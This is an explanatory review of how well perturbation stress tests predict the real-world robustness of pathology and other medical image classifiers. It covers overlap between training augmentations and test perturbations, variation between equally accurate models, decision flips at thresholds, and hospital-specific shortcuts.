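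With only a few models, rotation scores can easily appear related to performance under real technical variation. Four of the encoders that Bhat and colleagues tested with a 90-degree rotation also appear in Filiot and colleagues' PathoROB results, and the two rankings differ only in the order of Prov-GigaPath and UNI2-h. But with four models, agreement at least this close would occur by chance one time in six, and no scanner rotates tissue in a way that matters to the diagnosis.

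Even two measures of real variation can give different rankings. The SPECTRA study runs a second test, based on PLISM, on seven encoders. The encoder is given a tissue patch and has to find the same location among 256 patches from another scanner or stain. The table gives the results before fine-tuning.

| Encoder | PathoROB index | Found across scanners | Found across stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 85.4% | 69.6% |
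| Virchow | 0.815 | 75.8% | 59.7% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 97.8% | 83.0% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 75.2% | 56.0% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 93.9% | 76.1% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 86.8% | 68.2% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The rank correlation between the PathoROB index and retrieval is about −0.3 across scanners and close to zero across stains. Seven encoders are too few to establish a trend, but there are good reasons why the two measures might disagree. An encoder scores well on PathoROB if it places tumours from different hospitals together, while retrieval requires it to distinguish one patch of similar tissue from another. Retrieval scores are lower across stains than across scanners, but this doesn't prove that staining does more harm, because the patches compared across stains come from neighbouring sections and contain partly different cells.

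A stress test can therefore predict one kind of real performance but not another. A laboratory that wants to classify slides as benign or malignant should compare stress-test scores with real results on that task, even if an encoder's retrieval score is easier to get.

### An experiment that would give a clearer answer

A better experiment would use slides with known diagnoses, scanned on several machines. For staining, it would also need neighbouring sections from the same tissue, each stained by a different laboratory. Researchers would train many models on images from one scanner and one laboratory, then test each model on three versions of the same cases: the original images, images with simulated changes and images with real changes.

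For a fair prediction, researchers should set the simulation's strength using slides other than the test slides, because a simulation adjusted to match the test results would predict them by design. They should also rescan some slides on the original machine to measure how much the classifier's answers vary when neither the slide nor the machine has changed.

The analysis should separate what the stress test adds from what clean accuracy already shows. Let s be the score under simulated change, r the score under real change and c the clean score. Let r_sr, r_sc and r_rc be the correlations between each pair. The correlation between s and r after allowing for c, called the partial correlation, is

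(r_sr − r_sc × r_rc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_rc²))

Suppose the simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the clean score. The partial correlation between the simulated and real scores, controlling for the clean score, is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. The simulated test would then add very little to the prediction from the clean score, even though the correlation of 0.7 makes it look useful.

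The number of models matters as much as the number of slides. With 11 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.88. With 40 models, the interval narrows to 0.35–0.77, provided the models are reasonably independent.

Researchers also need to repeat the training runs, because noise in the scores obscures a real relationship. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that would persist if they trained and tested the models again. If the simulated scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the real ones 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an average correlation of √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55.

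Ranking models is only one use of a stress test. When a hospital has already chosen a model, researchers should also compare how much its performance drops under simulated and real variation, and check whether both change the same patients' diagnoses. Even if a simulated scanner and a real one each change 5% of diagnoses, the test is a poor guide when the affected patients are mostly different.

PLISM could support a first version now, since the release that the SPECTRA study used has more than 16,000 matching locations. The task would have to be recognizing tissue types, because PLISM's categories are tissue types rather than diagnoses.

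## What does the test show if the model was trained on the same perturbations?

If developers trained a model on the same perturbations that the test applies, a good score shows mainly that the training worked. It is weak evidence that the model will stay accurate under changes that weren't in its training, such as those a new scanner introduces.

Models are often trained on the same perturbations used to test them, because these are also standard training augmentations. *Towards interactive AI-authoring with prototypical few-shot classifiers in histopathology* lists changes in hue and saturation and added Gaussian noise as typical augmentations for tissue images. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes random jitter of the separated stains as the most common way to vary staining during training.

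A model that keeps its accuracy under a 20° hue shift does tolerate that shift, even if it was trained on hue shifts. But a laboratory usually tests hue shifts as a sample of the colour changes that real equipment could cause, and a model trained on that sample will probably do better on it than on the other changes. Quarter turns are an exception. Turning the glass slide by 90° would change the image in almost exactly the same way as rotating it in software, so a model that learned quarter turns in training has learned the real variation.

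### Three degrees of overlap

A test can use a setting inside the training range, a setting beyond it, or a transformation not used in training. *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (Tellez, Litjens and colleagues, 2019) gives the ranges of a typical training recipe for tissue images. The table compares some of these ranges with the settings Al Kafi and colleagues used to test their malaria classifier. The comparison assumes that the recipe gives noise on a scale from 0 to 1 and blur in pixels.

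| Perturbation | Range in training | Settings in the test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ×0.65 to ×1.35 | ×0.7, ×1.3 | Inside the range |
| Contrast | ×0.5 to ×1.5 | ×0.7, ×1.3 | Inside the range |
| Gaussian noise | σ up to about 25 grey levels | σ = 5, 15 | Inside the range |
| Gaussian blur | σ up to 0.1 | σ = 1, 3 | Same transformation, stronger |
| JPEG compression | Not used | Quality 30, 10 | Different transformation |

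Training with this recipe would cover every brightness, contrast and noise setting in the test. Only the images would be new, so the results for those settings would show whether the training had taken effect. The test blur is 10 to 30 times as wide as the training blur, which is too weak to see, so a good score on blur would show that the network tolerates much wider blur than it was trained on. A good score on JPEG compression would be the best evidence of general robustness, unless compression resembles something in the training.

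### Training on one change and testing on another

Early evidence on this problem came from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which tested people and three networks on altered photographs from 16 categories, such as dog and truck. It used twelve kinds of change and 82,880 human trials, in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. People and networks did about equally well on grayscale pictures, but people did better on rotated, blurred and noisy ones.

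Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on altered pictures. A network trained on one kind of change classified pictures with that change better than people did, but it improved little on other changes and sometimes got worse. For example, uniform noise, which adds a random value to every pixel, looks much like salt-and-pepper noise to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

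Training on more perturbations didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on every perturbation in the set except one of the two kinds of noise correctly classified only 11–14% of images with that noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The images with uniform noise were also grey and had their contrast cut to 30%, which may have made them harder to classify.

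In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and 31 kinds of change. A network trained only on clean digits averaged 90.4% accuracy on altered ones. Training on all 31 changes raised this to 98.0%. When they left the tested change out of training, the average was only 91.7%.

The averages combine very different results. Training on the other 30 changes raised accuracy on shifted digits from 56% to 87%, perhaps because scaling and shearing also move the strokes of a digit. But it lowered accuracy on digits with an inverted vertical stripe from 91% to 75%. Accuracy on rotated digits was 93.7% after training on clean digits, 94.3% after training on the other changes without rotation, and 97.4% when rotation was included. Mu and Gilmer conclude that such a benchmark loses its meaning if developers train directly on its corruptions.

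These networks were small or trained on fairly few images. Developers now usually train encoders on far more images and apply several augmentations at once, so accuracy may fall close to chance less often.

### Resemblance matters more than the name

Removing the test's own transformations from training, a common safeguard, may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small photographs altered by overlaying shifted copies of each picture. The training contained no motion blur, yet the networks did much better than a standard network on motion-blurred pictures. Overlaid, shifted copies look blurred, so the training had in effect included the test's perturbation.

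To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the features of a network trained without the augmentations under study. For a transformation t, they calculated f(t), the average change it causes in the features over 100 images. The distance between a set of training augmentations A and a corruption c is

d(A, c) = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where the minimum is over the augmentations a in a large random sample from A, and f̄(c) is the average of f over 100 random draws of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

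Mintun and colleagues then trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common augmentations, five geometric and four involving colour. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled their training augmentations. Brightness was one of the exceptions. They suggest that the features used to measure distance represent brightness poorly, so the measure may be a bad guide for brightness jitter.

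To test how much of a method's apparent gain remains on unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new ones, picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C and set their strength so that a standard network had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives each method's reduction in error compared with that network, calculated from their results.

| Training method | What it adds | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on dissimilar set (points) |
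|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Learned combinations of common changes | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | Noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Random mixtures of common changes | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | AugMix plus distortions made inside a network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost seven eighths of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix lost two fifths. Patch Gaussian trains the model on noisy images, and three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise. The methods that add more varied changes kept more of their gain. The figures for the combined method are rougher because another group trained that network with different settings.

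Five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, and three of them did better, so the new set wasn't simply harder. But the result depends on the corruptions chosen. Without two of the ten new ones, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no gain.

By this standard, training a tissue model with stain jitter partly prepares it for a colour-jitter test, and training it with colour jitter partly prepares it for a stain-jitter test. The two augmentations are not independent, even when they are listed separately.

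### Real gains at other laboratories

Augmentation may still help outside artificial tests, but to find out, researchers have to test on unaltered images from somewhere else, as Tellez and colleagues did. In a study involving nine laboratories, they trained networks on tissue from Radboud University Medical Center for four tasks: finding dividing cells, lymph-node metastases and prostate epithelium, and sorting colorectal tissue into nine classes. They varied only the augmentation and the colour normalization. The test images came mainly from other laboratories and differed clearly in stain from the training images.

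In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) summarize that comparison as showing that augmentation was crucial for good performance and that light changes worked slightly better than strong ones. No program altered the test images, so a network can't get this result by learning the program's transformation. However, Tellez and colleagues set their augmentation ranges by eye, aiming to cover the colours of the test images. If they looked at the other laboratories' slides while doing so, the test was somewhat easier than a test on slides from an unknown laboratory would be.

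Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, also found a real gain. They trained networks to detect dividing cells on eight breast-cancer cases from one laboratory and tested them on 50 cases from two others. A network trained without colour augmentation did badly on the new cases, partly because it mistook other low-contrast structures for dividing cells. The best method combined colour augmentation with a training penalty on features that reveal which slide an image came from. Its F1 at the new laboratories was 0.61, close to the best score at the original one (0.62). The augmentation was mild. It changed the contrast of each colour channel by up to 10% and shifted its values by up to 13 grey levels. Because it shifted red, green and blue separately, it also covered colour casts, which ordinary colour jitter can't produce.

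Augmentation mattered less in the other task, outlining nuclei in organs that the network hadn't seen. The training images for that task came from several hospitals, and a network trained without colour augmentation already did well. Augmentation seems to help most when the original images are uniform.

### How much of a gain depends on overlap?

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, measured the same gain with and without overlap between the training and test perturbations. They applied corruptions suited to each type of image in 12 medical datasets. Tissue images, for example, received air bubbles and stain deposits as well as changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. They then used the same corruptions as training augmentations.

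In one design, the network trained on every corruption in the test. In the other, the study divided the corruptions into five families (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific) and tested the network on each family after training it only on the other four. The study also tested RandAugment, a general-purpose method that applies random changes from a standard list. The table gives the AUC on corrupted images, multiplied by 100, and the gain from each kind of training.

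| Images | AUC without augmentation | Gain, RandAugment | Gain, tested family left out | Gain, all families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 92.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Blood cells | 97.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Skin | 78.1 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 66.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 84.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 9.2 |

On average, the gain fell from 9.2 points to four when the network had not trained on the tested family of corruptions. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what this training does for a fault that nobody anticipated. The full gain would matter to a clinic only if its images had the faults in the test. Di Salvo and colleagues chose the corruptions to imitate known artefacts, so some of that gain may well be useful, but they didn't test the network on naturally faulty images.

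RandAugment's average gain was almost the same as the held-out version's. The comparison slightly favours RandAugment, because its augmentations include brightness and contrast, which are also in the test. On tissue and blood cells, RandAugment did better than the held-out version, so choosing augmentations to suit the type of image had no clear advantage there except on corruptions seen in training.

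### Shifted evaluation

Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to recognize prostate cancer on slides from 30 Helsinki patients. They then tested the networks on a Dutch dataset altered with 15 image transformations and a grid of stain changes, which they call "shifted evaluation". They compared RandAugment and two related methods with their own, StrongAugment, which applies two to five random changes to each training image over wide ranges. All four methods did about equally well on the unaltered Dutch images. On the altered ones, StrongAugment's AUC was up to 0.5 higher.

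Some of that lead comes from overlap between the training and test perturbations. The test scaled the red, green and blue channels separately, and of the four methods only StrongAugment included this in training. But its networks also stayed accurate under noise, embossing and JPEG compression, which were not in its training. That is better evidence of robustness, although embossing exaggerates edges much as sharpening does, and StrongAugment includes sharpening.

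Training on a transformation did not guarantee that a model would pass a test on it, either. The augmentation method TrivialAugment varied brightness over a slightly wider range than StrongAugment, yet its AUC was 0.46 lower when Pohjonen and colleagues doubled the brightness of the test images. They suspect that StrongAugment did better because it combines many changes in one image. A test can therefore show that training on a perturbation failed, even when the test stays within the training range.

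They also collected new slides to test real variation. Four hospital laboratories in Finland stained sections from three prostate specimens on three types of glass, and two scanners produced 72 images. StrongAugment's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 images, TrivialAugment's on 28, and RandAugment-HE's (a version with stain jitter) on 10. It was at least 0.03 lower on only one image.

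The stress test therefore identified the right method but exaggerated the differences between methods. Under simulated stain changes, RandAugment and TrivialAugment fell to chance-level performance. On 48 of the 72 real slide images, StrongAugment led RandAugment by less than 0.03 or not at all. All 72 images came from three patients, so they cover variation in staining and scanning much better than variation in disease.

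### Foundation models fine-tuned for robustness

In 2026, two groups further trained existing pathology foundation models to ignore differences between laboratories and scanners. Both report large gains on PathoROB, a benchmark that tests robustness to differences between hospitals. How convincing those gains are depends on how independent the evaluation was.

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. On lymph-node images from five Dutch centres, the index rose from 0.54 to 0.90 for UNI2-h and from 0.02 to 0.70 for Phikon-v2. The researchers state that the training included none of these centres, which makes the result useful, but the fine-tuning could still have included images from the same scanner models at other hospitals.

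Nobody outside the group can check this, because the preprint *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* had no methods section as of September 2026 and did not specify the training data or how the group paired the images. Filiot and colleagues released two of the ten fine-tuned encoders, so others can at least test those on their own slides.

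The SPECTRA study discloses its method. It takes images of the same spot of tissue under two combinations of scanner and stain and trains the encoder to give them similar features, while keeping the features of other spots apart. The images come from PLISM. Training used five scanners and ten stains, which make 50 combinations, and the researchers kept two scanners and three stains for testing. The three kinds of evaluation differ in how independent they are:

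- **New scanners and stains in PLISM.** Success at matching patches across stains rose from 56–83% to 88–93%, depending on the encoder. The scanners or stains were new, but the spots of tissue were the same as in training, so the encoders may have learned those particular spots. Only 6 of the 41 test combinations had both a new scanner and a new stain.
- **PathoROB.** The images played no part in the training itself, but the researchers used the index to decide which saved version of each encoder to keep. The reported scores are therefore somewhat optimistic. The choice probably explains little of the largest gains, but it could matter more for the smallest.
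- **Three other benchmarks.** The researchers used these only for evaluation. All seven encoders improved at predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides, and most improved at classifying patches. These results are the most independent, but they mainly measure whether the features are still useful, and much less whether a diagnosis stays the same on another scanner.

Calibration, which shifted between scanners in Thiringer and colleagues' comparison, got worse for several encoders.

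Fine-tuning on PLISM also affects later stress tests. Schoenpflug and colleagues took their four simulated stains from PLISM, so an encoder fine-tuned with SPECTRA may already have trained on real slides with those stains. Their protocol is a fair test of the original UNI2-h and Virchow2, but a much weaker test of the SPECTRA versions.

### Unknown augmentations in pretraining

Even without such fine-tuning, a foundation model has usually been trained on altered images. Filiot and colleagues note that most recent pathology encoders are trained with DINOv2 or DINOv3. These methods, which need no labels, make several altered versions of an image and train the encoder to give them matching features. DINOv2's standard alterations include colour jitter, grayscale conversion and blur.

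An encoder trained on augmented images has learned to disregard some of the perturbations that a tester later applies. Developers often adapt the standard augmentation settings for tissue images and don't always publish the changes. A laboratory that trains a small classifier on the frozen encoder may therefore not know which augmentations the encoder was trained with, even if it describes its own in full.

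This makes it hard to compare encoders. If one loses two points under grayscale conversion and another loses six, the first may have better features, or its developers may have trained it on more grayscale images. Few laboratories have the slides or computers to find out by retraining the encoder without grayscale images. Testing at several strengths might give a hint. If accuracy stays steady up to a certain strength and then falls steeply, that strength may be the edge of the training range, though the drop could have other causes.

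### Practical remedies

The easiest remedy is for developers to disclose every augmentation used at every stage, from pretraining the encoder to training the final classifier, with its range, frequency and software library. They should also name any benchmark they used to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because choosing a model by its score on a benchmark makes that score less independent.

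Developers who control the training can hold out entire families of perturbations, as Di Salvo and colleagues did. They train one version of the model without colour changes and test it on colour changes, then train another without noise and test it on noise. The results estimate how well the method handles kinds of changes that weren't in the training. The model for release can still be trained on every family. Similar perturbations should be grouped in the same family, because a version trained without hue jitter but with stain jitter has still been trained on colour changes. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting transformations the way images are split in machine learning, into one set for development and a dissimilar set that nobody uses until the end.

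A buyer who can't retrain the model can choose perturbations that no developer is likely to have trained on, such as a tint that gets stronger across the slide. Ideally, the buyer keeps them private and chooses them after the developer has frozen the model.

The most independent check uses unaltered, labelled images from another site that had no part in training or in setting the augmentation ranges. One such site may not be enough. In Pohjonen and colleagues' study, the networks trained with RandAugment on the 30 Helsinki patients did about as well as those trained with StrongAugment when tested on four other datasets from Helsinki, Stockholm and Nijmegen. On slides from Vancouver, the RandAugment networks had an AUC of only 0.6 to 0.7.

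## Which faults do these tests expose, and which do they miss?

Perturbation tests expose classifiers whose predictions change when only an image's appearance changes, including some that seem as good as others on clean images. They miss faults that the alterations don't affect. A classifier can be consistently wrong, or rely on a trace of the source hospital that remains after every alteration, and still look stable.

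### Differences between equally accurate models

Training a neural network involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. A training procedure is underspecified if these choices lead to models that score equally well on the clean test set but behave differently on other images. The developer can't use that test set to choose between such models, so which one they get is a matter of luck.

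D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured the effect on photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pretrained starting point. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets. The four perturbations are at ImageNet-C's highest severity, and the last row is ObjectNet, a natural shift.

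| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 ResNets should be about half a point apart on clean images and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The choice of photographs can't explain the difference, because every copy was tested on the same ones. But a network with 20% accuracy has already failed, so the spread under pixelation only compares failed networks. The BiT results under low contrast are more useful, because those networks still classified almost half the pictures correctly and their scores varied nearly as much.

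Clean accuracy gave little indication of which copies would do well under perturbation. Every correlation between clean and perturbed accuracy was compatible with zero, as was every correlation between accuracies under two different perturbations. With 50 copies this rules out only strong relationships, but it suggests that a good score under one perturbation does little to predict the score under another. Taori and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicted most of the outcome under natural shifts, but their networks differed widely in clean accuracy, which can't be used to rank networks that all have the same clean score.

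Underspecification also affected results on real equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease and tested them on retinal photographs from five types of camera, one of which was not in the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not fully explain the greater variation. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

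A stress-test result applies to one trained model, so a laboratory should repeat the test whenever the vendor retrains, even with the same data and settings. Testing several models trained with the same data and settings can also help to find the cause of a failure. If they all fail in the same way, the fault probably lies in the training data or the task, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. If some pass, a robust model can be trained on the existing data, and the developer can choose one of the models that passed and confirm the choice on fresh images.

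### Decisions that flip and error rates that drift

A small change in a classifier's score matters if it moves the score across the operating threshold. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do. They rotated and mirrored the images and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes caused wrong diagnoses for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set, although developers had trained the networks with the same kinds of augmentation.

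For the network that Young and colleagues report in most detail, the median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 1.4 percentage points. On one set of 101 lesions, the threshold was a probability of 20.9%, so a rise of one point would change the classification of a lesion with a score of 20% from benign to melanoma. Sixteen of the 101 lesions (15.8%) crossed the threshold under at least one alteration. Adding alterations can raise this count but not lower it, so it isn't comparable with the flip rate under a single perturbation.

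Young and colleagues also tested the network on real repeat photographs. Clinic staff had photographed 79 lesions in the same collection more than once during a visit, and the network gave conflicting answers for 24 of them (30%). These photographs could differ in angle and magnification, and sometimes only one was taken with a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Rotations and brightness adjustments change an image less, which may be why they caused fewer conflicts. These simple alterations exposed the network's inconsistency but understated how often it occurred with real photographs.

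This kind of fault can leave the AUC almost unchanged, as in the earlier example of a darker scanner. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) trained four types of network on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions, then altered the test images with blur and with changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (the shape of the brightness curve). In most cases the AUC hardly moved, but at a fixed threshold the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients that the network flags) rose or fell together.

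A perturbation that shifts every score equally leaves the AUC unchanged but can substantially change the error rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.86. With the threshold midway between the two averages, sensitivity is 78% and the false positive rate is 22%. If a perturbation raises every score by half a standard deviation, sensitivity rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 40%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, the classifier would miss 10 cases instead of 22 and raise 356 false alarms instead of 200.

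Islam and colleagues also report larger changes for some diagnoses than for others, and disparities for under-represented groups such as Black patients, who made up 7% of the patients in CheXpert, their training dataset. Extra augmentation made the networks more robust overall, but some types of network then performed worse on women. An average over all patients would have hidden these differences between patient groups.

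The two vision transformers had much steadier error rates than the two convolutional networks. But when Islam and colleagues trained one of the transformers without pretraining it on ImageNet photographs, it lost much of its robustness. The pretraining may therefore matter more than the type of network.

### Missed tumours on prostate slides

If a classifier marks benign tissue as tumour, a pathologist will normally look at the area and correct the false positive, but a tumour marked as benign may never be checked. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) call these false negatives silent failures, and report that image artefacts caused them slightly more often than they caused false positives.

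One study tested a prostate-cancer classifier on six sets of slide patches from four institutions. Each set contained 50,000 tumour patches, 50,000 patches of benign gland and 20,000 of other benign tissue. Besides blur, compression, rotation and colour changes, the researchers simulated dust, greasy fingerprints, stray threads, tissue distortion and stray cells from other tissue.

Mild blur from a filter three pixels wide, which pathologists still considered tolerable, made the classifier miss 2,476 of the 50,000 tumour patches (5%). With a one-pixel filter, the next setting down, the classifier missed 372. A filter literally one pixel wide would change nothing, so those errors may come from another processing step. Running unfiltered images through the same steps would show whether they do. Rotation and mirroring did less harm, with an F1 above 0.97 in every set, while a simulated thread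 reduced F1 to as little as 0.92.

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues calculated these F1 scores only on patches that the classifier had labelled correctly before the alteration, so every set began with an F1 of 1.0 and the score could only fall. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 60 of the 900 correct answers became wrong and 30 of the wrong ones became right. Overall accuracy fell by 3 points, but it would have fallen by 6.7 points if only the 900 initially correct images had been counted. The study is therefore better evidence of which artefacts do harm than of how accurate the classifier would be in a hospital.

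A tumour usually covers many patches, so a classifier can miss one patch and still detect the cancer. But an expert pathologist examined the errors made under stronger blur and found that the missed patches often contained at most one tumour gland, or a tumour that closely resembled normal tissue. Small and well-differentiated cancers are therefore the most likely to be missed, and a test that reports only patch-level accuracy would not show this.

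Two results depended more on the test images than on the perturbation. Raising brightness or contrast harmed performance most in one set, which the researchers traced to a scanner that its operator had adjusted by eye. In three sets, the altered patches produced up to four times as many false alarms as in two others. The benign patches in those three came from tissue next to tumours, which often contains precancerous changes. The same classifier and perturbations can give a worse result when the benign cases are harder.

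The classifier also did better on altered patches from its own training set than on patches from the other five, so a stress test that reuses training images will overestimate robustness.

### Current pathology encoders

Yajnik and colleagues, whose results for noise and rotation came up earlier, ran the broadest of these tests on tissue images. They applied eleven perturbations to four public collections and tested two ResNets alongside the twelve pathology foundation models. They call their average AUC over a sweep of severities the Perturbation Performance Index (PPI):

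PPI = (1/L) × [AUC(τ₁) + AUC(τ₂) + … + AUC(τ_L)]

where τ runs from 0 to 1 over L evenly spaced severities. Stain changes gave values of about 0.6 to 0.75, between the 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression and the 0.8 to 1.0 for blur and geometric changes.

Yajnik and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of each perturbation, so the lowest values don't measure performance under ordinary scanner noise. A hospital shouldn't conclude from them that a slightly noisy slide makes these models useless.

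The index also isn't adjusted for clean AUC. Suppose one model's AUC falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.75 over the sweep and another's stays at 0.84. The first has a PPI of 0.85 and the second 0.84, so the model that lost 0.20 scores higher than the one that lost nothing. A model can reach a PPI of 1, which Yajnik and colleagues describe as perfect robustness, only if its clean AUC is also 1. Reporting the clean AUC and the loss separately would avoid the problem.

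Larger models were not clearly more robust. The index improved modestly from small to medium-sized models, then levelled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with more than a billion, such as H-Optimus-1 and Prov-GigaPath, did no better. Yajnik and colleagues call the correlation between size and robustness weak; it ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the four collections. With only 14 models, though, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.84. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that training data and design matter more than size. That may be right, but the models differed in all three, so the study can't separate their effects.

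Yajnik and colleagues also ran a second test, which leaves the images unaltered. An ordinary random split can put nearly identical patches, or patches from one patient, in both the training and the test data. To avoid this, they grouped the patches of each class by similar features into five clusters and assigned each whole cluster to one of five parts of the data. They trained the classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth, so the test images looked unlike the training images.

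The average AUC fell by 0.02 on NCT, a collection of colorectal tissue, and by 0.23 on PanNuke, which covers many types of tissue. Yajnik and colleagues attribute the large drop to overlap in PanNuke's usual split, where the same patients and slides can appear in both the training and test sets. A perturbation test run on that split would have started from an inflated score and would not have revealed the overlap.

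Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-Optimus models lost about 0.07 on average, while some older or smaller networks lost up to 0.36. The clusters may separate patients, tissue types or stains, so the test does not show what caused the loss.

### Stable and wrong

A classifier that labels every image "benign" is perfectly robust to perturbation, and it can also have high accuracy. On a test set of 950 benign images and 50 malignant ones, it's right 95% of the time, under every perturbation at every severity. A useful classifier that finds 90% of the cancers and recognizes 92% of the benign images has an accuracy of only 91.9%, which will probably fall when the tester alters the images. The useless classifier scores better on accuracy, accuracy drop and flip rate. Its fault is visible in its sensitivity of zero and its AUC of 0.5.

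*Beyond Robustness* (2021), a study of classifiers based on decision trees, uses the constant classifier to distinguish stability from robustness. A classifier is stable on an input if no permitted change alters its answer, and robust if that answer is also correct. The share of robust inputs therefore cannot exceed the clean accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 images and one perturbation, the classifier was right on 87% of the altered images, but right both before and after the perturbation on only 84%.

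Stability preserves whatever answers a model gives, right or wrong. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) works with three quantities: clean accuracy A, accuracy on perturbed inputs Ã, and the share of predictions that stay the same, A\*. With two classes, an altered image gets the right answer if the clean answer was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to change, then

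Ã = A × A\* + (1 − A)(1 − A\*)

A model with 90% clean accuracy that keeps 95% of its answers when images are altered has an accuracy on the altered images, Ã, of 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. If clean accuracy is below one half, greater stability lowers accuracy on altered images. For example, a model with 40% clean accuracy gets 44% of altered images right when it keeps 80% of its answers, but only 40% when it keeps them all.

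A stress test that counts only changed answers misses errors that stay the same. A classifier may call every example of a rare tumour benign, with or without noise. In Young and colleagues' skin images, some lesions received the same wrong diagnosis under every alteration, and such a test would count them as successes. Testers therefore need to measure correctness and stability separately for each important diagnosis.

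### Traces of the hospital

A classifier can also reach the right answer through a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the answer in its training data but has no medical connection with it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists examples from other research, including surgical pen marks beside skin lesions, chest drains in X-rays and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut passes a perturbation test if it can still recognize the cue in the altered images. Suppose a test set has 500 cancer slides and 500 benign ones. Hospital A supplied 400 of the cancer slides and 100 of the benign ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. A classifier that recognizes only the hospital, and calls every slide from A cancer and every slide from B benign, gets 800 of the 1,000 right. It gets the same 800 right after any perturbation that leaves the two hospitals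 distinguishable, even though it can't tell cancer from benign tissue within either hospital.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) showed in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures* that a network can easily recognize which hospital a slide came from. They used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals. Networks trained to identify the hospital had an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Differences between the hospitals' patients could explain only a little of this, because a network given clinical facts such as age and tumour stage instead of images averaged 0.623.

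Colour correction didn't remove the hospital signature from the images. With every method Howard and colleagues tried, including two forms of grayscale conversion, the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 for all six cancers. Hospitals also differ in the texture of their images, and colour correction left most of that difference in place.

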